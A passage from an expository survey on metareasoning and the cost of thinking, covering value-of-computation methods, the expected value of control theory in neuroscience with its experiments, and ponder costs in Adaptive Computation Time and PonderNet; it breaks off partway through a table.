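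Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, tested a refined version against alpha-beta search, a standard method that also skips irrelevant positions but otherwise searches to a fixed depth. Both programs judged positions by the same formula. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games and lost two, and it examined 76,371 positions, compared with alpha-beta's 4,640,323. Against alpha-beta looking two moves ahead, each side won eight games, and Russell's program examined about a fifth as many positions. The programs played few games, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in positions examined.

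Eric Horvitz developed a parallel theory at Stanford for medical decisions. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, call much the same quantity the expected value of computation. In their main example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She needs a mechanical ventilator at once if she is in respiratory failure, but otherwise the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. Doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold.

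The program calculates this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. An exact answer takes a long time, so the program keeps an upper and a lower bound and narrows the gap between them. On the computer that Horvitz and colleagues used, the gap typically halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the bounds are 40% and 90%. The probability is still very uncertain, but both bounds are above the threshold, so more computation can't change the recommendation and the program should stop. In tests on the network, they found that a decision threshold could be crossed well before the program reached its final answer.

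### Looking one computation ahead

The rule of repeatedly doing the best computation until none has a positive value is easy to apply if the agent evaluates each computation as though it were the last. With this approach, called myopic or meta-greedy, the agent can stop too early.

Suppose again that action A is worth 5, but that B is now worth 8 if two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and checking one costs 0.2. Before any check, B is worth 2 on average. After one check, B is worth 0 if the condition fails and 4 on average if it holds. The agent would still choose A in either case, so a single check isn't worth its cost, and a myopic agent takes A at once.

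An agent that looks two computations ahead does better. The first check succeeds half the time, and the agent is then in the original example, where B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8 and finding out has a benefit of 1.5. The second check costs 0.2, so it is then worth 1.3. The first check also costs 0.2, so it is worth 0.5 × 1.3 − 0.2 = 0.45, even though it can't change the decision on its own.

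In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) show that the assumption is "untenable in general", although their Othello program relied on it and still beat alpha-beta search. Hay and colleagues later proved that whenever the myopic rule calls for another computation, the best possible policy does too, so a myopic agent may think too little but never too much. If each computation helps less than the one before, as in the halving example in the first section, the myopic rule stops at the right point.

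### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

To plan several computations ahead, the agent has to treat thinking as a sequence of decisions. The standard mathematical description of such a sequence is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. In a meta-level Markov decision process, the states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are its computations and stopping. A computation moves the agent to a new belief and gives a negative reward, its cost. Stopping ends the process and gives a reward equal to the expected worth of the action that looks best at that point.

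Write V(b) for the most that an agent with belief b can expect to get. It is the larger of two quantities:

- the payoff from stopping, max over actions a of E[U(a) | b]
- the payoff from thinking, max over computations c of −cost(c) + Σ P(b′ | b, c) V(b′), where the sum runs over the beliefs b′ that c might produce.

The value of a computation is the payoff from doing it and continuing in the best way, minus the payoff from stopping now. In the example with two conditions, stopping at the start yields 5. If the first condition is found to hold, checking the second yields 6.5 − 0.2 = 6.3. Checking the first condition therefore yields −0.2 + 0.5 × 6.3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.45, which is 0.45 more than stopping.

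Hay and colleagues use this framework to derive an upper limit on how long an optimal agent thinks. Its average number of computations is at most the benefit of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. With two conditions, knowing everything would add 0.75 to the expected payoff, so if each check costs 0.2, the limit is 3.75 computations. The optimal policy performs 1.5 computations on average.

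No such limit applies to a single occasion. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, at a small cost each time. If the simulated successes and failures balance, the agent has the same belief it started with and the same reasons to continue. It can't recover the cost of earlier simulations, so only the value of the next computation matters. Very occasionally, an optimal agent will therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth.

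### Why the exact solution is out of reach

The number of possible beliefs grows much faster than the number of things to think about. An agent that can look up k unknown rewards, each good or bad, has 3^k possible beliefs, because each reward is either unknown, known to be good or known to be bad. With 15 rewards there are about 14 million beliefs, which a computer can handle, but with 31 there are more than 600 trillion.

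*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, gives reasons to doubt that any method can avoid going through them all in the general case. In one example, a newspaper has to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight, and it knows exactly how much any given amount of computing time on each city's routes will save. With five hours, the best plan saves 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best plan saves 4 by spending all six on the third city. One extra hour changes the whole plan, so the newspaper can't build a good plan by adding an hour at a time.

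Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from computations that help only after some delay. If returns always diminished, a fast method would exist. But many algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves, and some stall, then improve again after switching methods. Deciding which of several actions to evaluate is also hard in this sense, even if evaluating each one takes a single step.

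### Learning when to think

An agent can instead learn an approximate rule from practice. Callaway and colleagues do this with Bayesian metalevel policy search, the method they propose in *Learning to select computations*. It starts from the fact that the benefit of thinking usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the benefit of doing one computation and then acting, which is what the myopic rule uses. The upper one is the benefit of knowing everything. A third quantity is the benefit of knowing everything that bears on the computation in question, which is useful when most of the unknowns don't matter. The method estimates the value of a computation as

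w₁ × (one-step benefit) + w₂ × (benefit of knowing everything) + w₃ × (benefit of knowing everything relevant) − w₄ × cost.

The first three weights add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, because starting to think often commits the agent to more thinking later. In the example with two conditions, setting w₂ to 1 and w₄ to 1.5 gives 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is the exact value because the agent makes 1.5 checks on average. The method finds good weights by trying a set on many simulated problems, measuring the reward minus the cost of computation, and using the results to choose the next set.

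Callaway and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the agent predicts which of two outcomes will occur, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It can first collect up to 29 pieces of evidence, each at a cost. Whatever that cost, the learned policy was never more than about 5% worse than the optimal one. On average, it was 20% better than the myopic rule.

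In the second problem, the agent chooses among two to five options and must decide which to simulate and when to stop. The learned policy scored 0.654, against 0.660 for the optimal policy and 0.60 for the myopic rule. An agent that always thought for as long as it could scored 0.20, because the penalty for so many simulations lowered its score. A general-purpose deep reinforcement learning method scored 0.58, although it trained on more than five times as many episodes as the learned policy. Using the three quantities in the formula evidently greatly reduced the amount of training the learned policy needed.

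The third problem was planning a route through a branching tree whose rewards were hidden until the agent looked at them, and each look lowered its score. In the two smallest trees, where calculating the optimal policy was feasible, the learned policy achieved 98% of the optimal score. Across all the trees, it scored 0.392 per step of the route, compared with 0.307 for the myopic rule and −1.74 for looking at everything.

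These are all toy problems, and two limitations of the method could matter more in larger ones. The time to calculate the benefit of knowing everything grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The method also assumes the agent has an exact model of what its own computations do.

### Who sets the cost?

The programs described so far weigh benefits against costs while they run, but in every case a person set the cost. Russell and Wefald made it a function of time alone. For the Othello games, Russell adjusted this function for each opponent so that the program would play at least as well as alpha-beta search. He therefore chose the cost of time to produce a desired standard of play, much as Liu and colleagues used a multiplier to meet a token budget, except that Russell set his value by hand. Hay and colleagues assign a fixed cost to every computation, which they call a simplification,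 and Callaway and colleagues also use a constant.

Horvitz's cost depends more on the world. In the ventilator example, delay harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure, and treating her becomes less beneficial with time until it is no better than not treating her. The cost of a minute's thought therefore depends on how likely she is to need the ventilator, and would differ for another patient. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* develops this way of representing delay. Somebody still has to judge how much harm a delay does and enter the answer, because the program doesn't learn the cost from its own experience.

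These programs mostly learn about the benefits of computation. Horvitz and colleagues measured how quickly the bounds narrow and proposed that a program could use idle time to collect more measurements. Russell used statistics from Othello games to predict how much a position's value might change. In Bayesian metalevel policy search, the program learns the four weights. The weight on cost, w₄, is the closest of these to a learned cost signal because it reflects how much further thinking a computation is likely to lead to, but it only multiplies a cost that the designer has already chosen.

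The meta-level decision process works with any cost function, so the cost does not have to be fixed in advance, and the agent can estimate it for itself. Later researchers have used the same framework to model how the brain learns the value of control and to reward language models for useful reasoning.

### The cost of deciding how much to think

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects that this leads to an infinite regress. An agent that wants to avoid wasting effort on a problem has to reason about its reasoning, which also takes effort. To avoid wasting that effort, it needs a third level of reasoning about the second, and each new level takes additional effort.

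One reply is to do the difficult part in advance. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, accept that an agent can seldom find the best sequence of computations for each decision, because this is often harder than the decision itself. They propose that the designer, or a training process, search once for the best program that a given machine could run in a given environment. The agent then runs that program and doesn't have to justify each computation from first principles.

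Callaway and colleagues' last experiment shows how little time choosing a computation can take. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run slow weather simulations of one city at a time. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city. Simulations carry no penalty, so time is the only constraint. With weights learned in advance, choosing the next simulation took about one to three milliseconds. Even when the experimenters allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, the manager lost at most one simulation, and the decisions were better than if the simulations had been spread evenly across the cities. This comparison leaves out training time, so the method makes most sense for decisions that come up repeatedly.

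Another reply is to budget time for the extra levels. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides the total time into time spent solving the problem, time spent planning how to solve it, and a small constant for working out the division. In the simplest case, the agent does no planning and only decides when to stop. The quality of its answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), and each second of delay subtracts c from the answer's value. The best stopping time is ln(k/c)/k, which takes almost no time to evaluate. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles, it should think for only 2.23 seconds.

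These figures also show when metareasoning isn't worthwhile. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for the calculation, which hardly matters. But at the higher cost of delay, thinking for the best length of time gains the agent only 0.021 over acting at once, so a calculation that took more than about 0.27 seconds would use up the whole gain. At the lower cost, it could take almost six seconds before doing so.

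Planning can be worth much more when it speeds up the work that follows. Suppose an agent needs an answer that is 90% complete. At k = 0.1, this takes 23 seconds. If each second of planning raises k by 0.1, the fastest approach in Horvitz and Breese's model is to plan for 3.8 seconds and then work for 4.8, for a total of 8.6 seconds. If each second of planning raises k by less than about 0.004, the agent shouldn't plan. *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, a companion study of real inference problems, found that the value of such planning depended strongly on how the cost of delay was modelled.

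Neither reply shows that an agent can think for exactly the right length of time. The budget also relies on work done in advance, because somebody had to find a simple formula and measure k. But the regress is a problem only for an agent that requires a perfect answer at every level. An approximate rule is worth using whenever it saves more computation than it uses.

An agent that prepares its rule in advance and keeps only a stopping point can't adjust when the cost of computation changes. Bayesian metalevel policy search partly avoids this problem by keeping the cost in its formula, but the best weights still depend on the cost. In the prediction problem, the best-fitting weight on cost was 4.5 when a computation cost 0.001 and 1 when it cost 0.1. A policy trained at one cost would respond immediately to a very different one, but not in the best way until it was retrained.

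## Does the brain weigh effort the way metareasoning weighs computation?

A metareasoning program keeps computing as long as the expected improvement in its decision is worth the cost. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain makes a similar calculation to decide how much cognitive control to exert. On their theory, it chooses a control signal, which has an identity (the task it supports, such as naming an ink colour) and an intensity (how strongly it supports that task against habit). The expected value of control, or EVC, is the expected payoff from the signal minus its effort cost:

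EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal).

The sum is over the possible outcomes, and the state includes the situation and the person's condition, including their motivation. The brain sends the signal with the highest EVC.

The Stroop task, the earlier example of naming the green ink of the word "red", shows how this works. Years of reading have made the connections from written words to speech much stronger than those from colours to speech, so without control a person says "red". A control signal for colour naming boosts the colour's side of the competition. If the signal is weak, both answers become active at once, which slows the person down and leads to errors. A stronger signal makes "green" win more often but takes more effort. Here are some made-up numbers, with nothing earned for a wrong answer:

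| Intensity of control | Chance of saying "green" | Cost | EVC if "green" pays 5 | EVC if it pays 10 | EVC if it pays 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Low | 60% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Medium | 85% | 3 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 31 |
| High | 95% | 6 | −1.25 | 3.5 | 32 |

The best intensity of control is low when the reward for a correct answer is 5, medium when it is 10 and high when it is 40. Difficulty has a less regular effect. If the ink were so faint that even intense control raised the chance of success to only 15%, the best choice at a reward of 10 would be to exert no control.

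The value of an outcome also includes what it makes possible later:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (highest EVC available afterwards),

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. This matters when effort now improves performance later. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, trained 26 rats to tell two kinds of image apart. Early in training, the rats looked for longer than would have earned them the most water per minute, and one of them gave up over 20% of its possible reward rate this way. But looking longer also helped them learn faster, and by the end more than half the rats were collecting over 99% of what they could. A theory that counted only immediate reward would treat those slow early responses as a mistake.

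The theory assumes that control has a cost that rises with intensity, but it doesn't explain why. According to *Wagers for work*, researchers don't know which parts of working memory and control are the most costly.

### The anterior cingulate cortex

Shenhav and colleagues assign the calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. On their account, the dACC detects signs that more control is needed, such as errors, pain or conflict between two responses. It then estimates the EVC of the available control signals and selects one, which the lateral prefrontal cortex puts into effect.

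Some of the best evidence comes from patients who had surgery on the dACC. People usually respond faster to a conflicting stimulus if the previous one also conflicted, presumably because they have already increased control. In a 2012 study by Sheth and colleagues, the patients showed this adjustment before the operation but not afterwards. Brain scans also fit the theory. Kouneiher and colleagues found in 2009 that dACC activity rose with both the difficulty of a task and the stakes. McGuire and Botvinick found in 2010 that the more a demanding task engaged a person's dACC, the more that person later avoided the task.

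Other findings that Shenhav and colleagues cite as support are harder to interpret. In one experiment, dACC activity was highest when people chose to skip a demanding visual search and so presumably needed the least control. Scans also show more dACC activity when a conflicting stimulus follows an easy one than when it follows another conflicting one, but recordings from single neurons show less. Shenhav and colleagues suggest that the scans reflect monitoring and the neurons reflect the choice of signal. That may be right, but a theory in which one region does both can explain almost any pattern of activity.

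The dACC is active in so many tasks that it has been called a Rorschach test for neuroscientists, as Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*. The main rival account is that the dACC compares outcomes with expectations and signals surprise. Another is that it tracks the value of leaving for something better, as a foraging animal must. Kolling and colleagues found in 2012 that its activity rose with the value of searching elsewhere. Shenhav and colleagues later tested a wider range of values and found that activity fell again once searching was clearly the better option, so activity seemed to depend on how hard the choice was.

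A more direct test appeared to favour surprise. In a 2020 study by Vassena and colleagues, 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of symbols worth different amounts of money. A model of surprise matched dACC activity better than a version of the EVC theory in which people settle for less evidence when the options are close in value, so that they beat the deadline. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, reanalysed the choices and found that this kind of control wasn't needed to explain them. People might have needed less evidence as time ran out, and a model with no control also reproduced the behaviour. Ritz and colleagues also question why people would adjust a decision process according to which option is better if they already know the answer. Their reanalysis, which shares an author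 with the EVC theory, removes apparent evidence against the theory but doesn't provide new evidence for it.

Vriens and colleagues try to combine the accounts in a model that uses surprise to learn how much control to exert and that penalizes control. The model reproduced dACC activity in the 2020 choice task, a foraging task and a memory task in which people kept up to eight words in mind. In the memory task, activity rose with the number of words but surprise didn't, which is a problem for an account based on surprise alone. However, the researchers compare dACC activity with the model's control signal alone in the memory task and with control plus expected value in the choice task, which makes it easier to get a good fit.

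The EVC theory has also led researchers to a wrong prediction. In *Motivational control of habits*, a preregistered brain-imaging study, the researchers expected dACC activity to rise when a cue prompted people to work for a reward that had lost its value, because people would need control to resist. Activity fell instead. The researchers took this to mean that people hadn't increased control, so the theory may be wrong about when people exert control even if it is right about the dACC. It could also be right about when people exert control but wrong about the dACC, because the brain could weigh the payoff and cost of control in another region or across several.

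### Learning what control is worth

Calculating the EVC of every possible control signal takes time, and a person doing the Stroop task has less than a second to stop themselves from giving the wrong answer. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, therefore proposed that the brain learns to predict the value of control from features of the situation. Like Bayesian metalevel policy search, their Learned Value of Control (LVOC) model makes metareasoning faster by doing most of the computation in advance.

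The model starts from the meta-level decision process in the previous section. The states are again beliefs, now about the brain's own processing as well as the outside world, and the actions are control signals. When the agent sends signal c in state s, it receives a meta-level reward

r(s,c) = u(X) − cost(s,c),

where X is the outcome of what the person then does and u(X) is what that outcome is worth to them. In a Stroop task with payments, u(X) for a correct answer is the money plus the satisfaction of getting it right.

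The brain can't store a separate value for every belief it might have, so the model estimates the value of a signal with a weighted sum. For a single control signal of intensity c, the estimate is

LVOC(s,c) = w₀ + Σ wₖfₖ + w_c c + Σ vₖfₖc − w_T T − cost(c).

Each fₖ is 1 if feature k, such as green ink, is present and 0 otherwise. T is the response time. The weights wₖ measure how good a situation is regardless of control, so they don't affect the choice of intensity. The weight w_c measures how useful control is in general, and vₖ measures how much more useful control is when feature k is present.

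To see how a feature changes the choice, suppose w_c is 1, cost(c) is e^(2c−1) and response time doesn't matter. The model should increase c until a little more control adds as much cost as value, which happens when 2e^(2c−1) = 1, or c = 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If green ink then comes to predict a payment and its weight v rises to 2, the condition becomes 2e^(2c−1) = 3, and c rises to 0.70.

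The model learns the weights by Bayes' rule. It keeps a probability distribution over all the values they might have and updates it after every trial:

P(weights | all experience) ∝ P(weights | earlier experience) × P(latest experience | weights).

Weights that predicted the latest reward well become more probable. To choose a control signal, the model draws two random sets of weights from this distribution, averages them and picks the signal that the average rates highest. Early on, the draws vary a lot, so the model tries different intensities for the same stimulus and can learn that more control works better. With experience, the draws become more alike and the model's choices become more consistent.

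In the simulated Stroop tasks, the model also starts each trial at the previous trial's intensity and adjusts from there, so its control has some inertia. People may find such adjustments costly. *The Cost of Regulating Effort* reports that cues about reward and difficulty affected performance more when they applied for longer.

### Five experiments

Lieder and colleagues tested the model on five published experiments. In a visual search task, people had to find a T among three Ls, each letter inside a coloured circle. The T was always in the green circle during training, and people got faster at finding it. They slowed down when it later appeared in circles of other colours. In a Stroop task, people earned money for correct answers on two of the four ink colours, and they became faster and more accurate on those two.

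The third experiment used a flanker task, in which people name the colour of a central square and ignore the squares on either side. Correct answers earned a reward on a random quarter of trials. When all the squares had the same colour, people responded 27 milliseconds faster after a rewarded trial of the same kind than after a rewarded trial with conflicting colours. According to the model, this happens because a reward reinforces whatever level of control a person has just used, but it predicted a difference of only 7 milliseconds.

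The other two experiments varied how often control was needed. In a Stroop task, people did better on conflicting stimuli when a feature of the stimulus usually signalled conflict. Adding a distinctive font that carried the same information didn't help them further. The model explains this too, because when two cues always appear together, neither gets full credit. In the last experiment, people named the animals in pictures that had an animal name printed on top. When the names on pictures of cats had usually been wrong, people also exerted more control for new pictures of cats.

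Lieder and colleagues compared LVOC with two simpler models. The associative model strengthens the link between a feature and a control setting whenever a reward follows. The win-stay lose-shift model repeats a setting that has just worked and otherwise switches. The researchers scored the models with either the mean squared error or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores are better on both.

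| Experiment | Measure | LVOC | Associative | Win-stay lose-shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual search | BIC | 1,817.8 | 9,763.2 | 3,449.9 |
| Stroop with paid colours | BIC | 45.3 | 1,333.9 | 2,454.8 |
| Flanker | Squared error | 1.35 | 3.33 | 19.4 |

LVOC clearly outperforms the simpler models, but they weren't very strong alternatives. In the Stroop and flanker tasks, they could only switch control fully on or off, while LVOC could choose any level in between, so some of its advantage may not come from how it learns. The visual search result is impressive because the researchers didn't fit any parameters to those data, although they took the time per glance from the same study.

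Later work suggests that people learn which way of thinking to rely on, as well as how hard to concentrate. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, people learned from the results of their decisions whether to follow moral rules or weigh costs and benefits. What they learned also affected donations they made about two hours later.

### Does the model learn what control costs?

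The five experiments changed the reward for control or how often control was useful, but not the cost of a given amount of control. They are therefore mainly evidence about how people learn the benefits of control.

The LVOC equation subtracts two costs, only one of which is learned. The learned cost uses w_T, the weight on response time, which is an estimate from experience of what each second is worth. In the Stroop and flanker simulations, however, Lieder and colleagues fixed the opportunity cost of time at $8 an hour. They say that a person could estimate a changing cost from experience, but these simulations didn't include a changing cost.

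The model starts with a function for the intrinsic cost of control, cost(c), and never revises it. For the Stroop and flanker tasks, this function is e^(ac+b), and the researchers chose a and b separately for each experiment so that the model would match people's behaviour. The value of a, which determines how steeply the cost rises with intensity, was 1.6 for the Stroop task with paid colours and 5 for the animal pictures. It is hard to tell whether people's costs differed that much or whether a was compensating for something else in the model.

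The model could partly compensate for a wrong cost function, because it learns from rewards with the cost already subtracted. If the cost of control were higher than the function implied, the general weight w_c would fall and the model would exert less control. But w_c would also fall if control became less useful, so it isn't an estimate of cost.

In this model, human effort is only partly a learned cost signal. People learn when control is useful and can learn what their time is worth, but they don't learn the cost of control itself. They still weigh that cost every time they act, unlike a network whose designer removed the penalty after training. The brain may have learned the cost function long before the experiment, but we couldn't tell that from a model fitted to a single session.

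More recent work still treats the cost this way. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* uses the EVC theory with a cost equal to effort times a coefficient, and adds a belief about whether effort makes any difference. In such a model, a person with depression might make little effort because they expect it to achieve nothing, even if their effort cost is no higher than anyone else's.

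*Worth the work?* provides better evidence for a learned cost, since it found that monkeys' cost of physical effort changed with experience. The study couldn't examine changes between sessions, so this may have been a short-lived adjustment. Mental effort may also work differently.

### Learning to exert too much control

A model that adds up the values of separate features will make errors when those features interact. In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) used this to test whether people could learn to exert control that didn't benefit them. Thirty people saw colour words in mismatched ink. On every trial they could either name the ink colour, which takes control, or read the word, which takes little. Only one of these was rewarded, and participants had to learn which from experience.

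In the first 320 trials, a single feature always determined which task earned points. Blue ink might mean that colour naming earned points, and in a later block the word "red" might mean the same. The last 200 trials combined these features in new ways. A stimulus with only one of the two features still earned 10 points for colour naming, but "red" in blue ink earned 10 points for reading the word and nothing for naming the colour. If each feature has come to add 6 points to the predicted value of control, a person who adds them up will expect control to earn 12 points on "red" in blue ink, when it actually earns none.

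Three groups of ten people saw stimuli with just one of the features on 0%, 20% or 50% of trials in the last phase. The researchers kept the overall share of trials that rewarded colour naming at half in every group. As the model predicted, people wrongly named the colour more often when both features were present than on control trials that also rewarded reading. This mistake was more common in the groups that had seen more single-feature stimuli, and those groups earned points more slowly. Participants improved over the 40 trials with both features, but the error rate stayed high. Tiredness can't easily explain these errors, since tired people should prefer to read the word.

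The model did not predict that people in those same groups would also name the colour too often on control trials, which shared no features with the stimuli in question. They seem to have learned that control was worthwhile in general. Bustamante and colleagues could reproduce the result by letting the model learn the general value of control faster, but they made that change after seeing the data.

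Bustamante and colleagues compared LVOC with win-stay lose-shift and with a model that links features directly to particular buttons, and LVOC fitted much better than either. A model that linked blue ink to the instruction "name the colour", without representing effort, would be a more serious rival because it would also add up the two links and make the same mistake. The cost of control was again a given function, and the researchers say their predictions hardly depend on its exact values. The experiment therefore suggests that people overestimated the reward for control, rather than that they learned to find control less effortful.

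### Comparing the two theories

| | Value of computation | Expected value of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent chooses | The next computation, or to stop and act | Which task to support with control, and how intensely |
| What it gains | A better decision than it would make now | The expected payoff, including future rewards |
| What the cost depends on | Time, in Russell and Wefald's theory | Intensity; LVOC adds time |
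| What it learns | Mostly how much computations help | In LVOC, when control pays and what time is worth |

The gains in the two theories are more similar than they appear. The value of computation compares thinking further with acting now, and the EVC theory can likewise compare control with no control. In the Stroop example with a payment of 10, medium control has an EVC of 5.5 and no control has an EVC of 1. The difference of 4.5 is the 7.5 that medium control adds to the expected payoff minus its cost of 3.

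However, a computation helps by showing that another action would be better, whereas control in the Stroop task helps people do what they already know they should do. Lieder and colleagues connect the two by treating a response as the result of accumulating evidence, with control determining how much of the evidence comes from the colour and how much from the word.

The clearest disagreement is about whether time is the only cost. If it were, people should always use as much control as they can on conflicting Stroop stimuli, because control makes them both faster and more accurate. Yet they did better on the colours that paid, so they must have held back on the others. People also avoided harder versions of the N-back and card tasks that took no longer than the easy ones. A cost that rises with the intensity of control explains both results. On its own, the Stroop result could also arise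 if people had a fixed supply of control and saved it for the trials that paid. Researchers could check by paying one group on every trial and another on none, so that neither had any reason to save control for particular colours.

Metareasoning models can include a cost of intensity too. The two theories then describe the same problem, and measuring how much control people exert can't distinguish them. Experiments can still show whether people calculate the value of control or rely on values they have learned. Suppose Bustamante and colleagues had told participants the new rule before the last phase. People who calculated the value from the rule would have switched at once to reading the word "red" when it was printed in blue ink, while people who relied on learned values would have kept naming the ink colour for a while.

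To test whether people learn the cost of control, researchers would have to change that cost while keeping the rewards of control the same. If people hurried through unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones when their time became more valuable, LVOC could explain this through its weight on response time. But if experience of more costly control made people demand more money for a new task, even though the task's length and their chance of success were unchanged, they would have learned something about the cost of control that LVOC leaves out.

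## What does a ponder cost do to a neural network?

Unlike the cost in a metareasoning program, a ponder cost acts only during training, when it influences the rule by which the network will later stop. Graves designed his method, Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state, a list of numbers, from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item. With ACT it can update several times before moving on:

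1. After each update n, an extra "halting unit" computes a value hₙ between 0 and 1 from the current state.
2. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step, N, where the total reaches a threshold, which Graves set at 0.99.
3. Each step before the last gets its halting value as a weight. The last step gets the remainder, R, which is whatever is needed to bring the weights to 1.
4. The network's output is the weighted average of its outputs at all N steps. It averages its states in the same way and carries the result to the next item.
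5. The ponder cost for the item is N + R.

Suppose the halting values for one input are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The running total is 0.2, then 0.5, then 1.1, so the network stops after three steps. The remainder is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the ponder cost is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times the total ponder cost for the sequence.

The formula includes the remainder, R, because N is a whole number. A slight change in a halting value usually leaves N the same, so training couldn't use N alone to adjust the halting values. R changes smoothly. If the first halting value rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the network still takes three steps, but R falls to 0.45 and the ponder cost to 3.45. Training therefore raises the early halting values until the total crosses the threshold a step sooner.

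### Where τ acts

Training changes each halting value according to its gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For a single input, the gradient for any step before the last is

(∂L/∂y)(yₙ − y_N) − τ,

where L is the prediction error, y the averaged output and yₙ the output at step n. The first term measures what happens to the error when weight moves from the last step to step n. For the last step the gradient is zero.

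Suppose that in the example the correct output is 1, the outputs at the three steps are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the error is the squared distance from 1. The averaged output is 0.74. Moving weight from the third step to the first raises the error at a rate of 0.26, and moving it to the second raises the error at a rate of 0.104. If τ is 0.01, both gradients are positive, so training lowers both halting values and the network will tend to compute for longer. If τ is 0.2, training still lowers the first value but raises the second. If τ is 0.3, training raises both.

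The time penalty τ affects the network only through the gradient. The trained network computes its halting values from its state and fixed weights, so it contains no number that represents τ.

### What Graves found

Graves's clearest result was on parity. The network saw 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to decide whether they added up to an even number. Graves trained 20 networks at each value of the penalty, τ. Without ACT, networks got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. At intermediate values of τ, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of non-zero inputs. When τ was too high, the number of steps stayed about the same and the networks got the harder cases wrong. Trained networks stayed far below the limit of 100 steps, which served mainly as a safeguard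 early in training.

The effect of the penalty τ varied with the task. Networks learned to add numbers at every penalty tested, and those with the highest penalties used about one step per digit. On sorting, ACT cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed about nine times as much computation.

ACT barely improved the prediction of Wikipedia text, but the networks computed for longer at spaces between words, and longer still at commas and full stops. They spent no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict and which more computation would not make easier. An agent that weighed the value of computation would allocate steps in the same way, but the networks did so without calculating that value.

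### Low expected time, long computation

A more obvious penalty would be the expected number of steps. This is the average of the step numbers, weighted by the probability of stopping at each one, if each halting value is treated as the chance of stopping at that step once the network has reached it. In a footnote, Graves reports that networks trained with this penalty learned to "cheat".

The networks produced a first halting value just below the threshold, then values of zero, and then a high value at the step where they stopped. Suppose the first value is 0.98, the next eight are zero and the tenth is 1. The probability of stopping is 0.98 at step 1 and 0.02 at step 10, so the expected time is 0.98 + 0.2 = 1.18 steps. But the network computes ten steps, because the halting values don't add up to 0.99 until step 10. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, and the networks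 compensated for this by making the numbers in their final outputs and states much larger than those in the first. ACT's own ponder cost for the same ten steps would be 10.02.

None of this requires the network to have a notion of cost. Training found weights that lowered the loss, and the loss did not measure the computation performed.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit but changed what its values mean. Each value, λₙ, is the probability of stopping at step n given that the network hasn't stopped already, so the probability of stopping at exactly step n is

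pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁).

With the same values as before, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.336, which leaves a 22% chance of continuing past the third step. In use, the network randomly decides at each step whether to stop, and it outputs the result from the step where it stops, not an average.

The training loss is

Σ pₙ × (error of the output at step n) + β × KL(p‖prior).

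Each output now has its own error, so the trick in Graves's footnote would fail. The poor first output would account for 98% of the loss, no matter how large the numbers in the tenth output were.

The second term replaces the ponder cost. The prior is a default distribution of stopping times, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is 0.2, the default averages five steps. Ignoring any maximum, the divergence for some simple halting policies is:

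| Halting policy | Average steps | Divergence from the default (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always stop after step 1 | 1 | 2.32 |
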